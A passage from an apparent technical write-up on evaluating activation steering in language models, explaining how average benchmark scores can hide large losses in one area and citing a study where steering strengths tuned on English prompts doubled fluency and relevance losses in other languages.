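A capability budget catches only the losses its tests measure, but each added test gives a harmless steering setting another chance to fail. An average score can also hide a large loss in one area. If steering ruined every answer in an MMLU subject that made up 2 percent of the questions, the total score would fall by at most 2 points. That drop would pass a 3-point budget if the test were large enough to keep the margin of error small.

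The prompts also have to resemble those the model will receive in use. Yang and colleagues chose strengths on English prompts and then applied them to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the 2B model, steering with the difference of means increased expression of the concept by 0.31 in both settings. But the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58, as did the loss in how well the replies addressed the request, from 0.27 to 0.61. A test of concept expression alone would have missed these larger losses.
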